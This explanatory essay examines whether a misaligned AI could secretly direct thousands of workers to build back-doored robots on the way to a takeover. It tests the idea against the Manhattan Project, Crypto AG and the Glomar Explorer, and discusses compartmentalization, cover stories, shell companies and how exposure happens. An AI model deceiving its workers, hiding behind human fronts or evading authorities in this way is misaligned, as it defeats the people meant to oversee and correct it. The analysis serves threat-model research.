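# Could a misaligned AI direct a large human workforce in secret?

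## What is the scenario, and what would have to stay secret?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize control of human affairs and people cannot take it back. Some accounts of how this might happen include a step in which a misaligned AI pays thousands of people to build robots, factories or data centers, and neither they nor anyone else realises in time what the work is for. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. Whether such a step could work is partly a question about AI, but more a question about payrolls, buildings, company registers and what people notice at work, for which there is a long historical record.

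### Why an AI would need human hands

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, a milestone she calls a self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. To keep running, it would need robots to repair the power supply and the buildings around the chips. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. Cotra wrote that AI systems clearly could not do this yet. An AI that got rid of people before it could do this would eventually stop running, because its hardware would wear out.

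In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, disagree by decades about how long AI will depend on humans. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. Cotra argues that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so better AI would quickly make the existing robots useful. Lee doubts that the hardware is good enough. He argues that no robot matches the human hand's sense of touch, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor does not replace a worker who lasts thirty years.

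They agree, however, that an AI could do a great deal by directing people well before robots can do everything. Cotra imagines a thousand unskilled workers keeping an AI population running, wearing head cameras and earpieces through which the AI directs them. Lee accepts that this kind of arrangement could come a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, although he hopes people would refuse to tolerate it. He also thinks it would take far more than a thousand workers. He guesses tens of millions, because mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces are scattered across the world and somebody has to be present at each.

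*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same dependence. People would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so industrial growth would start fairly gradually, and AIs could design the robots and manage the workers. There may well be a period, whether ten years or fifty, in which an AI can plan a factory but needs people to staff it. A misaligned AI in that position might coerce people, build openly and let everyone assume the work is ordinary business growth, or deceive people, which is the secret workforce scenario.

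### Where the idea appears

Holden Karnofsky described this scenario in 2022, in the appendix to the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. His AIs are no cleverer than people, but they are very numerous. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. The AIs would be vulnerable because most of their servers would stand in a few known areas, which people could attack or switch off if everyone could see that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity. They would therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property where they could run servers and factories and build robots undisturbed. Human allies, won over by deception, threats or promises, would acquire it for them. Because the property would officially belong to humans, he argues, the authorities could find the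 danger very hard to detect. The AIs could then work with "(unwitting, or allied) humans" to manufacture large numbers of robots with back doors, hidden means of access that would let the AIs take control of the robots later.

Karnofsky calls this appendix speculative, and he mentions the unwitting workers in a single word. He does not say how many there would be, what they would believe they were making, or how long they would believe it. Cotra is about as brief. She writes that AIs might reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, "perhaps in secret", as the misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. For both writers, the hidden workforce is one step in an argument mainly about something else, and neither tests it.

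The RAND Corporation's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team tried to disprove this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. It concluded that an AI would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to integrate with key physical systems, the ability to operate without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it while it avoids detection (The Sociable, *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025). Michael J.D. Vermeer, the RAND scientist who proposed the project, adds in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI lacking any one of the four would fail.

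The RAND list covers what an AI would need to cause extinction, which is a higher bar than takeover, so not every item applies here. The last two do, and they are connected, because an AI that can't yet manage without human maintainers has to get people to do its physical work. Vermeer writes that the AI must hide its actions "long enough for it to succeed", which is more exact than "avoid detection" because it allows for discovery afterwards.

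The RAND case closest to a hidden factory is the climate one, in which an AI would evade international monitoring and arrange the production of a few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases. Vermeer notes that this is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. According to The Sociable, the team said the AI would have to hide its intent, its actions and their effects, and admitted that it was unclear how an AI would be instrumental in bringing the scenario about.

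### Who knows what

An unwitting worker neither knows nor suspects the real purpose of the work. A semi-witting worker suspects that the stated purpose is false but does not know the real one, or avoids asking. A witting participant knows the real purpose. Karnofsky's scenario needs at least two of these kinds, since the allies who acquire the property may well know whom they serve while the people on the assembly line do not. People can also change category, as when an unwitting worker begins to suspect that the stated purpose is false.

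These differences already matter in criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers AI agents, systems that pursue a goal with limited human supervision, that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. Someone who does not know that a task is part of a crime lacks criminal intent, and under the innocent agent principle their liability is likely to depend on what they knew. Krook would also hold hired people responsible on other grounds, including recklessness, which seems to describe some semi-witting workers. However, these cases involve a few strangers doing short tasks, and keeping a secret from thousands of employees who return every day and talk to each other is a different problem.

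The usual method is compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their own task requires. Krook's model is the heist film, where the mastermind is sometimes the only one who knows the whole plan and the rest of the crew are told only what they need to know. He observes that the original plan fails in almost all of these films. People who aren't told what a project is for tend to guess, so a cover story gives them a false but plausible explanation before they do.

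A shell company is a registered company with no real business of its own, often used to hold property or hide an owner. A hidden principal is the party that directs an organisation, unknown to its staff or to the public. Hidden principals have so far been human, such as a government or an investor who wants to stay anonymous. These human cases are relevant to the AI scenario because people have already tried to conceal much of what a misaligned AI would have to conceal.

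### Four secrets

The scenario involves four secrets: that the project exists, what it is for, who directs it, and that the director is a misaligned AI. Anyone who learns the project's purpose also learns that it exists, and anyone who learns that a misaligned AI is directing it also learns who the director is. Otherwise, each secret can be kept or exposed independently of the others.

Karnofsky's headquarters, for example, at first stands in plain view as human property, with a human owner on the deed. Its existence is public, but its purpose and director are secret. Later the headquarters has grown, and it has become clear that AIs there are seeking autonomy, gathering resources and doing some unethical things. People then know who the director is, and that it is an AI with aims of its own. But Karnofsky thinks the full scale and nature of the threat could still be ambiguous, so part of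 the second secret, the purpose, would have outlasted the third and fourth. In human history, other combinations have been kept secret. The calutron operators of the wartime Manhattan Project, for instance, knew they were doing war work but not what their machines were for. Saying that a project "stayed secret" is therefore not much use as evidence without specifying which of the four secrets held, against whom, and for how long.

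The AI would have to keep the secret from both its workers and outsiders. Workers see little beyond the inside of the building, while outsiders such as tax offices, banks, neighbours and analysts with satellite images see the outside and the paperwork. A cover story that satisfies one group may look odd to the other.

The fourth secret has no real precedent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* envisages AIs routinely managing construction sites and production lines. A worker in such an economy would learn nothing unusual from taking instructions from an AI, even through the camera and earpiece that Cotra describes. The AI would only have to hide that the chain of command ends with it and that no human above it chose the goal. Ordinary employees would have few chances to find that out, just as few of them know who ultimately owns the company they work for, but other people make a point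 of checking who owns companies.

### A reference case

Claims about leaks, records and satellite images have to be tested against a specific project, so this section assumes a two-year project at one company with 5,000 workers and three sites. The first site makes motors and electronics, the second assembles robots, and the third houses servers. The company advertises its jobs, pays its taxes and tells everyone that it makes warehouse robots. That is true, but it leaves out that the robots contain a back door and that the company's nominal owner takes orders from a misaligned AI. A few people who front for the AI may know this, but the 5,000 workers don't, at least when they are hired.

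| Secret | State in the reference case | Does its loss count as exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Open from the first day | No |
| Purpose | Warehouse robots in the cover story, robots the AI can take over in fact | Yes |
| Director | A human owner on paper, a hidden principal in fact | Yes |
| Nature of the director | Known to the human fronts at most | Yes, since it gives away the director as well |

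These figures are assumptions, not a forecast. The workforce of 5,000 is in the range of Cotra's "thousands" but far below Lee's tens of millions. Both of those numbers refer to keeping an AI civilisation running, which is a bigger job than starting to build robots for one. On Lee's view 5,000 is much too small, which makes the scenario generous to the AI. If the AI cannot keep the secret from 5,000 people, it certainly cannot keep it from tens of millions, and success with 5,000 would still leave most of Lee's problem unsolved.

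Two years is also a generous assumption. Cotra mentions a present output of perhaps 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and asks what would follow if production doubled annually. A company that made 10,000 robots in its first year and doubled its output each year would have made 30,000 after two years and would pass a million only in the seventh. Cotra describes an AI civilisation of reasonable size as having millions of bodies. At that rate, two years would produce only a small fraction of the robots needed, and the secret, or something that replaced it, would have to last much longer. An AI that was much better than people at designing factories might increase production faster.

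The scenario could also assume a larger workforce than an AI would need. Cotra and Lee discuss a second route, in which very capable systems in a data center direct people and robots in laboratory research until they develop tiny self-replicating machines. This might take far fewer people than a robot factory, and evidence about large workforces would have little bearing on it. Cotra does not think one can assign a very low probability to this route. Lee is more doubtful about how fast it could go.

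### What counts as exposure

In the reference case, exposure happens when someone with the power to act learns what the work is for or who is directing it. Such people include the police, a regulator, a bank that can freeze the accounts, and the developer who can shut the AI down. If a welder guesses correctly and tells his brother, that isn't exposure, although it may lead to it. A journalist's article doesn't count either until an official reads and believes it.

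An investigator might discover that a company's owner on paper is a front without learning for whom. The investigator would probably suspect a tax evader, a criminal group or a foreign state, and if that guess was wrong, would still not know the company's purpose or who was really directing it. The investigation could still end the project, because the authorities can close a company for tax fraud or unsafe wiring without finding out what it was for. A misaligned AI would therefore need to avoid ordinary law enforcement as well as exposure.

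The headquarters in Karnofsky's scenario might become strong enough that people who know what it is hesitate to attack it, and exposure at that stage would come too late to help. He expects some warning signs before a takeover but doubts they would be enough to stop it, because in civil wars and revolutions people have quickly started fighting once they saw a chance of success.

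## How did the Manhattan Project keep most of its workers ignorant, and where did it leak?

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The US Army took it over in 1942, and General Leslie Groves commanded it from that September. Most of its workers learned what they had been making when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. It is probably the best-known case of a large workforce that did not know the purpose of its work, so it is the obvious first case to examine when asking whether a misaligned AI could direct such a workforce in secret.

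### The size of the workforce

Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the project's peak workforce at about 130,000, comparable to that of the American car industry. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found a slightly lower peak of 125,310 in a once-secret personnel report. He points out that both figures understate how many people worked on the project in total, because workers kept leaving and being replaced. He estimates that roughly half a million people, or about one American in 250, worked on the bomb before the war ended.

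Turnover matters for secrecy because people who leave take what they noticed with them. About 17% of the construction workers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, left each month, as did 6.6% of those who ran the finished plants. If the 5,000 workers of the reference case left at the lower rate, the company would need about 330 replacements a month. By the end of the two years, nearly 13,000 people would have worked there, and about 7,900 of them would have left.

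Oak Ridge was a new town on former farmland. Groves first planned it for 13,000 residents, and by 1945 it had 75,000, as the chemist Bill Wilcox recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview* (2006). Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant had 22,000 workers at its peak. About 10,000 young women, many just out of high school, operated the plant's 1,152 calutrons, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*.

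### What a calutron operator did

A calutron separates two forms, or isotopes, of uranium. Uranium-235 can fuel a bomb but makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Theodore Rockwell, an engineer on the project, describes the process in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Operating Oak Ridge's "Calutrons"* (2007). Heaters vaporised a uranium salt, a stream of electrons charged the vapour, and a strong magnet bent the particles' paths into semicircles. The heavier particles swung a little wider, so the two isotopes fell into different receivers. Wilcox puts the gap between the streams at perhaps a quarter of an inch. Iraq later used the same method in its own secret nuclear programme.

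The operator saw none of this. She sat in a separate room at a panel of meters and knobs labelled with letters that meant nothing to her. She watched the needles, wrote down the readings, and turned a knob when a needle reached its upper or lower limit. If she could not bring it back within range, she called a supervisor. One instructor, Bob Ellingson, taught the controls in terms of money, so that his pupils could remember how the parts affected each other without learning what they were.

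Operators could separate uranium without having heard of it because their meters showed how well the process was working. The voltages and the magnetic field determined where the beam landed, and the current at the receiver showed how well the beam was hitting it. An operator only had to keep the needle in the right place. Rockwell compares the operators to a country boy who can tune an old Model T by touch although he knows no engineering.

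The readings could still have revealed something, because the uranium fed into the calutrons became richer in uranium-235 over time. George Banic, who worked on the calutrons, explains in Y-12's *Both construction and operations continue to increase* that staff fitted shunts, which divert part of an electric current, so operators always aimed for the same reading. They could not tell from the dial that the material had changed.

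Accounts differ about what superiors told the operators. Gladys Owens remembered a man telling her training class that he could explain how to do the job but not what it was, and that "if our enemy gets it first, God help us!" Rockwell says the operators believed they were making some sort of catalyst that would be important in the war. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account from the National Counterintelligence Center, partly supports him, confirming that officials gave workers at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant, a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. They presented it as information that employees were receiving only because their jobs required it, which probably made it more believable. The accounts may differ because different groups heard different things.

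Some operators learned part of the truth. Wynona Butner, who had some training in chemistry, and a few others guessed that the product came from near the bottom of the periodic table, where uranium is. Willie Baker said that someone once let slip that they were building a bomb, but that she had no idea what an atomic bomb was. The leak had no effect because she could not use the information.

Owens and her classmates were closer to semi-witting than unwitting workers, because they knew their employer was hiding the purpose of their work and agreed not to ask about it. In the reference case, the company claims to have nothing to hide. Its workers therefore have less reason to be curious, but they also haven't agreed to ignore what looks odd.

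### The contest with the scientists

At Ernest Lawrence's Berkeley laboratory, which had developed the calutron, every operator had an advanced degree in physics or engineering. Some of the Berkeley scientists doubted that high-school graduates could do the job. Tennessee Eastman, the company that ran Y-12, therefore set up a contest between the scientists and the young women, with each group running a bank of panels of the same size, according to Y-12's *Bob Ellingson remembers*.

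The women won easily. They left the controls alone until a meter reached one of its limits, while the scientists kept adjusting them in search of the highest reading, so the machines never settled.

The women's ignorance probably helped them only indirectly. They had learned a good rule and had no theory of the machine that might have led them to depart from it. A physicist who followed the same rule should have done as well. Lawrence's explanation was that his men had been trying out improvements, which is believable because that was their job.

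The women also relied on better-informed people, who had designed the machines and kept repairing them. The first calutrons at Y-12 started in November 1943 and broke down almost at once. Engineers had to take a magnet apart before they found that rust and dirt were causing short circuits in its cooling system. So the contest is good evidence that an operator did not need to know the purpose of her work, but the plant as a whole still needed people who knew a great deal about it.

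Much of the work in a robot factory would resemble the operator's job more than the engineer's. A worker can fit a motor to a robot arm and test it against a gauge without knowing who will control the arm.

### How the Army kept the secret

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". The Army put employees into small teams that could not inspect or discuss each other's work. It split up the plants' blueprints so that no one person could learn much from them, and divided orders for equipment and raw materials among different places and suppliers.

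It also used a range of other measures, which depended to very different degrees on the war:

| Measure | Use in the project | Needed a wartime state? | Needed patriotic trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalization | Small teams, each confined to its own part of the work | No | Partly, since workers had to accept not being told |
| Fences and badges | Guards controlled entry to the sites | No | No |
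| Pledge of silence | Every worker signed one | Partly, for the threat of prosecution | Yes |
| Dismissal | Some people who asked too many questions lost their jobs | No | No |
| Censored mail | Censors read and cut private letters | Yes | Partly |
| Undercover agents | Counterintelligence staff took ordinary positions in offices and plants | Mostly | No |
| The draft | The Army took suspects into military service | Yes | No |
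| Press code | Editors agreed not to mention atomic energy | Yes | Yes |

Several former operators remembered inquisitive colleagues suddenly disappearing from their jobs, and *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* (Lantero, 2018) reports the same. These are recollections, but a few such cases, or even rumours of them, would have discouraged questions. On Wilcox's first day, a vice president told him that he would be working with uranium, that he must never say the word again until after the war, and that he could go to jail if he did. From then on he called it "tuballoy".

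The draft let Groves remove people he suspected of leaking, a power that no employer has. When agents identified people at the Berkeley laboratory who were passing information to the Soviet Union, the laboratory dismissed them. Where it could, the Army then drafted them into harmless postings where it could watch them. Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Groves also had Rossi Lomanitz, a student of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, sent to the Pacific on "fairly ungrounded" suspicions.

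In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters to follow a voluntary code and avoid a list of subjects that included atomic energy and uranium. It advised against complete silence in the areas around Oak Ridge and Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State. The Army's purchase of land at Hanford had forced people to move and led to court cases, so a local newspaper that ignored the project would have drawn more attention than one that reported it. The Army therefore allowed local stories that did not reveal the project's purpose, in effect giving up on hiding its existence there.

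The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that, according to the project's own history, secrecy rested mainly on patriotism and loyalty to the men at the front. Security officers had little choice but to appeal to these feelings, because they could not tell most workers what they were protecting. A misaligned AI running a company could use badges, confidentiality agreements and dismissal, but it could not draft a suspicious employee or ask the country's editors not to report on its factory. Few people would feel as loyal to a maker of warehouse robots as wartime workers felt to soldiers.

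### Leaks, rumours and questions about money

Information still got out despite these measures. From September 1943, security staff investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information, most of them apparently accidental. Some turned out to be harmless. For example, several Protestant ministers in the South alarmed investigators by preaching about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, which they had read about in a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. The count of 1,500 therefore includes some false alarms, and it leaves out any leak that security staff never heard about.

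Newspapers broke the censorship code several times. In late 1943 a Washington Post columnist wrote that a Senate committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar War Department project in Washington State. Around the same time, Tennessee papers quoted a general who mentioned secret work at Oak Ridge, officially the Clinton Engineer Works, on a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely.

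Wellerstein (2013), in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, judges the worst to be an article in the Cleveland Press of March 1944. Its author, John Raper, had heard about Los Alamos, the laboratory where scientists were designing the bomb, while on holiday in New Mexico. He reported roughly where it was and how many people lived there, named Oppenheimer as its director, and described how workers passed unfinished pieces from one person to the next. He did not discover the laboratory's purpose. Local people had told him it was developing poison gas, explosives, or a beam that would stop the engines of German aircraft.

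Groves blocked any follow-up and considered having Raper drafted, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. The military commander of Los Alamos told Groves that Santa Fe was full of rumours, because thousands of local construction workers had been employed at the site. He also passed on a local headmaster's account that everyone in Santa Fe had known some scientific project was under way, but had lost interest when months went by and nobody learned any more. Neighbours can therefore know that something is hidden and still get used to it, which helps anyone trying to keep a secret.

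Wilcox recalls that railway staff at Oak Ridge asked an Army officer why 3,000 full freight cars arrived every week and left empty. The officer said he would give them his business when he had something to ship. The Y-12 plant sent its product to Los Alamos in a briefcase. The staff had noticed a real clue to the plant's purpose, but they did not know enough physics to interpret it.

People with the right training were better able to work out the secret. In a reply below the Restricted Data post, the writer says that the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov realised there was a bomb programme when he noticed that articles about nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and that a group of Indian physicists also worked it out. Wellerstein says that by the summer of 1945, shortly before the bomb was used, it was an "open secret" among politicians and journalists in Washington that the Army was working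 on an atomic super-weapon.

Keeping the secret from Congress was a different problem because Congress controlled the money. At first the Army paid for the project out of a general engineering budget. When it needed at least $600 million for the 1945 financial year, it decided it had to tell some members. In February 1944 the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, and two colleagues explained the bomb to three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June Stimson briefed four senators. The legislators promised to get the funds approved without a debate that would reveal their purpose.

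That worked for a year. In February 1945 Albert Engel, a member of the House Appropriations Committee who had heard rumours of waste, refused to approve the next request without more information. Stimson and another congressman talked him out of objecting in public by promising him a visit to some of the project's installations. Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge in May and came back ready to support the budget. He had noticed large sums going somewhere he could not see, though he had not discovered their purpose. A bank or an auditor might notice the same thing about a private company. The Army could deal with Engel by letting him in on the secret, since he wanted to win the war as much as it did. A misaligned AI could not count on an auditor to react that way.

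### Who could have given the purpose away?

Only project officials and leading scientists understood the project's goal, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Why Join the Manhattan Project?*. There seems to be no exact count of them. Wilcox says that 73,000 of the 75,000 people in Oak Ridge had no idea what was going on, which leaves about 2,000 who had some. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand employees at most, and Wellerstein notes that most of the people living there did not know the final goal either. Including senior staff at the university laboratories, company managers and officials in Washington, the total was probably a few thousand, or a few percent of the peak workforce. This estimate is rough because it relies on round numbers from Wilcox, a chemist.

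The damaging leaks came from the laboratories, where many of the people who knew the project's purpose worked. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a large part of what he knew about the bomb. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the same laboratory, helped a second group of spies obtain classified data. Soviet agents also found sources among the staff of the Berkeley and Chicago laboratories. They often recruited Communists and sympathizers by arguing that the American government was delaying victory by holding back information from an ally. Compartmentalization had cut the number of people who could betray the project's purpose to a small fraction of the workforce, but several still did.

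The Army also failed to notice the most serious leaks at the time. Its agents learned of the spying at Los Alamos only in the late summer of 1945, and Fuchs remained free until 1950. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page of the official history, written in 1944, according to which prompt action had prevented any substantial leak of information. This error shows that an organisation's belief that it has kept a secret is weak evidence that it has.

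The Manhattan Project had to tell its physicists about the bomb because only they could design it. A misaligned AI could do the scientific and planning work itself, so it might need far fewer people who knew the project's purpose, which would make secrecy easier.

### What ignorance cost

The scientists complained about compartmentalization more than about any other part of the security system. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that it had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, because researchers in different compartments each had half of an idea about uranium-235. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month and said that working under the policy was like doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". James Franck, another physicist, accepted in September 1945 that the Army had been right to insist on secrecy, but said it had wasted talent and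 time.

Groves claimed the opposite, that compartmentalization had kept people at their work and improved efficiency. Neither man was neutral, and nobody can rerun the project to check Szilard's eighteen-month estimate. Both may have been partly right. Szilard was talking about research, where progress often depends on combining results from different places, while a calutron operator had no results to combine. If so, secrecy would slow a hidden project mainly in design and problem-solving, and have little effect on the production line. An AI that did the designing itself might avoid much of this delay, as long as it could diagnose problems on the factory floor without a well-informed engineer on the spot.

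### How far the case supports the scenario

The Manhattan Project is good evidence about only one of the four secrets, the purpose of the work, which the Army hid from most of its workers and neighbours. The usual inference is that if the Army could employ well over 100,000 people on a bomb without their knowing it, an AI could employ a few thousand on robots. But in the Army's case the other three were not secret. The project's existence was never hidden from the people of eastern Tennessee or Santa Fe. Everyone knew that the government was in charge, which was a large part of why they cooperated, and the nature of the director was not in question.

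The project also had to hide its purpose from workers only until the bombing of Hiroshima, about three years after the Army took over. No calutron operator had to remain ignorant for much more than two years. The robot company of the reference case would probably have to keep its secret for much longer. And while the enriched uranium left the plant in a briefcase, the company's products would sit in customers' warehouses, where customers could take them apart.

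The difference that counts most against the inference is that the authorities helped to keep the Manhattan Project secret, whereas in the reference case they must not find out. The FBI, the Army, the censors and eventually the leaders of Congress all helped. When a journalist or a congressman came too close, Groves and Stimson could call on the state to stop him, or let him in on the secret. Even with this help, Wellerstein thinks the project needed some luck to stay more or less out of sight.

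Wilcox did see one kind of secrecy that did not depend on the war. He spent his first summer on the project in an Eastman Kodak research building in Rochester, New York, where Kodak's own chemists guarded the methods for making colour film as closely as he guarded uranium. Locked doors seemed natural to them, but they knew what the product was and which company they worked for.

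## Have ordinary companies hidden their real owner or purpose from their own staff?

Workers at Oak Ridge knew their government was hiding something, but employees of an ordinary company usually assume they know what it sells and roughly who owns it. In the reference case, 5,000 people would take jobs on that assumption and be wrong, so the closest precedents are businesses that misled their own staff. Four are reasonably well documented in public: a Swiss manufacturer, a mining ship, a hotel and a phone company.

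### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, agreed to buy it for about $5.75 million. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) is based on an internal CIA history and a German oral history that the Washington Post and the broadcaster ZDF had obtained.

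The new owners wanted to read other governments' messages. Crypto built secure machines for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. The weakened machines looked secure, but the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, had designed their inner workings so that it could break their encryption, sometimes within seconds.

A Liechtenstein law firm hid the buyers behind shell companies, a method developers also use to buy land discreetly, and behind bearer shares, which required no names in the registration documents. Sture Nyberg, who ran the company from day to day, was the only member of the new board who knew about the CIA's involvement. His successors as chief executive also knew, although Miller says only that the last of them likely did.

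Crypto had just over 180 employees before the sale and more than 250 by 1975. Nobody seems to have published a count of the insiders who knew, but judging by those named, there were probably only a handful at any one time, perhaps 2% of the staff. More people knew outside the company, including officers of both agencies. At least four other governments either knew of the operation or received intelligence from it.

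### The engineers who grew suspicious

Managers often let the engineers believe that the encryption designs came from Siemens, the German conglomerate, which was in fact advising the company. The engineers still wondered why the designs' flaws were so easy to find and why managers kept blocking fixes.

Peter Frutiger, an engineer at Crypto, had long suspected that the company was working with German intelligence. On trips to Damascus he apparently repaired the machines that Syria had bought. The NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic, and in 1977 the chief executive, Heinz Wagner, fired Frutiger. The firing infuriated the CIA, which would have preferred to keep him on the payroll so that he stayed quiet.

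In the same year, a former head of research at Crypto told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it weaken the machines it sold abroad. This account comes from *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by GPDel, the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence. The committee does not name him, but he may well have been Frutiger. He was right about who directed the company and for what purpose, 43 years before the public found out.

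The police asked the army's signals office to check. The office wanted to examine a machine that Crypto had sold abroad, but did not get one until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user manual. By then the police had put off opening a formal investigation.

Customers in the reference case could take the robots apart, but this may protect them less than one would expect. Government specialists who had been told what to look for examined a Crypto machine and could not settle the question.

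In 1978 Wagner hired Mengia Caflisch, an electrical engineer whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Juerg Spoerndli, tested the company's machines. They became convinced they could break one model's code by comparing only 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read the messages. The factory put it into 50 machines before managers noticed. They sold those machines to banks and went back to the weak design for the rest.

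Wagner eventually told a few of the researchers that Crypto "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They wrongly took him to mean that the German government restricted the technology. This explanation seems to have satisfied them for a while, and it helped to protect the real owners.

Caflisch and Spoerndli had become semi-witting workers, and both stayed for years. Caflisch left in 1995, partly because of her doubts. Spoerndli worked there for 16 years. He sometimes told himself that it might be better if the Americans knew what dictators were doing, which he now calls a poor excuse. Neither seems to have protested publicly at the time, unlike some technology workers who have protested over military contracts.

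The two agencies decided they could not keep interfering without an explanation. In 1979 they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, as the company's scientific adviser. The agencies' codebreakers gave him new designs at secret meetings, and he passed these designs to the engineers, who found it hard to argue with someone of his standing.

Engineers might become suspicious even if an AI did the design work. At Crypto, the NSA did the sensitive design work, and some engineers became suspicious anyway. Engineers used to receiving designs from an AI might not find unexplained ones strange, but they would probably still notice if their managers told them to leave an obvious fault alone.

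### The salesman and the leaked history

Iran arrested Hans Buehler, one of Crypto's best salesmen, in Tehran in 1992 and held him for nine months. He knew nothing about the CIA's involvement or the weakened machines. Crypto paid $1 million for his release, using money the BND secretly supplied, and fired him soon after he came home. Buehler suspected that the Iranians knew more about his employer than he did, and he began talking to journalists. In 1994 he appeared in a Swiss television report with Frutiger, whose identity the programme concealed. Michael Grupe, then the chief executive, went on television to deny charges that he knew were true.

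The Swiss police questioned Buehler again, along with 20 current and former employees and board members. Only two could describe any tampering, and the others had heard rumours. The police traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money in it. In May 1995 they reported that they could not establish who owned the company.

Swiss foreign intelligence could have told them. GPDel found that the service had known since the autumn of 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto, but had told the police it had no sign of this. It was using what it knew to break the weak machines' encryption itself. This counts as exposure by the standard of the reference case, but the officials who knew did nothing to stop the arrangement because it was useful to them. Someone who discovered that an AI was behind a company might also keep quiet if they benefited, for example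 through a share in the profits.

At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts after the publicity, but Iran started buying again almost immediately. The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993. By the mid-1990s only American government money was keeping the company in business, and the CIA sold what was left of it in 2018. Miller and his broadcasting partners published the story in February 2020, nearly fifty years after the purchase. They could report it in such detail only because the owners had written it down.

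### The Hughes Glomar Explorer

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank about 1,500 miles north-west of Hawaii. The CIA decided to lift the wreck from a depth of more than three miles without the Soviet Union finding out. The agency's engineers concluded that only a ship with a huge mechanical claw could do it, according to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*. Nobody could hide such a ship, so the CIA needed a cover story. The billionaire Howard Hughes agreed to pose as the owner of the ship, the Glomar Explorer, and to claim that it would mine manganese nodules, lumps of metal ore on the sea floor.

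The ship's existence was therefore public, but its purpose and director were secret. The naval historian Norman Polmar told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that crews on Soviet vessels watched much of the recovery in the summer of 1974 without knowing what was happening. He added that the cover story had prompted real research into seabed mining.

There seems to be no reliable count of how many people built and crewed the ship, or how many knew what it was for. A shipyard welder could presumably have believed the mining story, but the crew members who brought up part of a submarine could not have kept believing it. The CIA also tried to limit who knew within the government. In an oral history from ADST (2016), an American diplomatic history association, a former official recalls that the agency at first planned to tell only one or two people in the State Department, apart from those who processed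 the papers.

According to the CIA, a burglary led to the project's exposure, rather than a leak by a worker. Just before the ship sailed in June 1974, thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and stole secret documents, one of which linked Hughes and the ship to the CIA. The CIA called in the FBI to recover that document, and the FBI asked the Los Angeles police for help. Their search attracted attention, and by the autumn journalists were hearing rumours.

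The CIA's director, William Colby, asked journalists who had found out not to publish, and they agreed for a while. The Los Angeles Times printed a partial account on 7 February 1975, and the columnist Jack Anderson told the full story in a national broadcast on 18 March. The submarine had broken apart during the lift, and the CIA was preparing to go back for the lost section. By late June the Soviet Union had sent a ship to guard the site, and the White House cancelled the second attempt.

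The secret lasted at most seven years after the submarine sank, which was long enough for one attempt but not for a second. The weak point was a document that recorded who was really in charge. An AI might not need to write anything down, but the people acting as its front might well keep a record to protect themselves.

### The Greenbrier bunker

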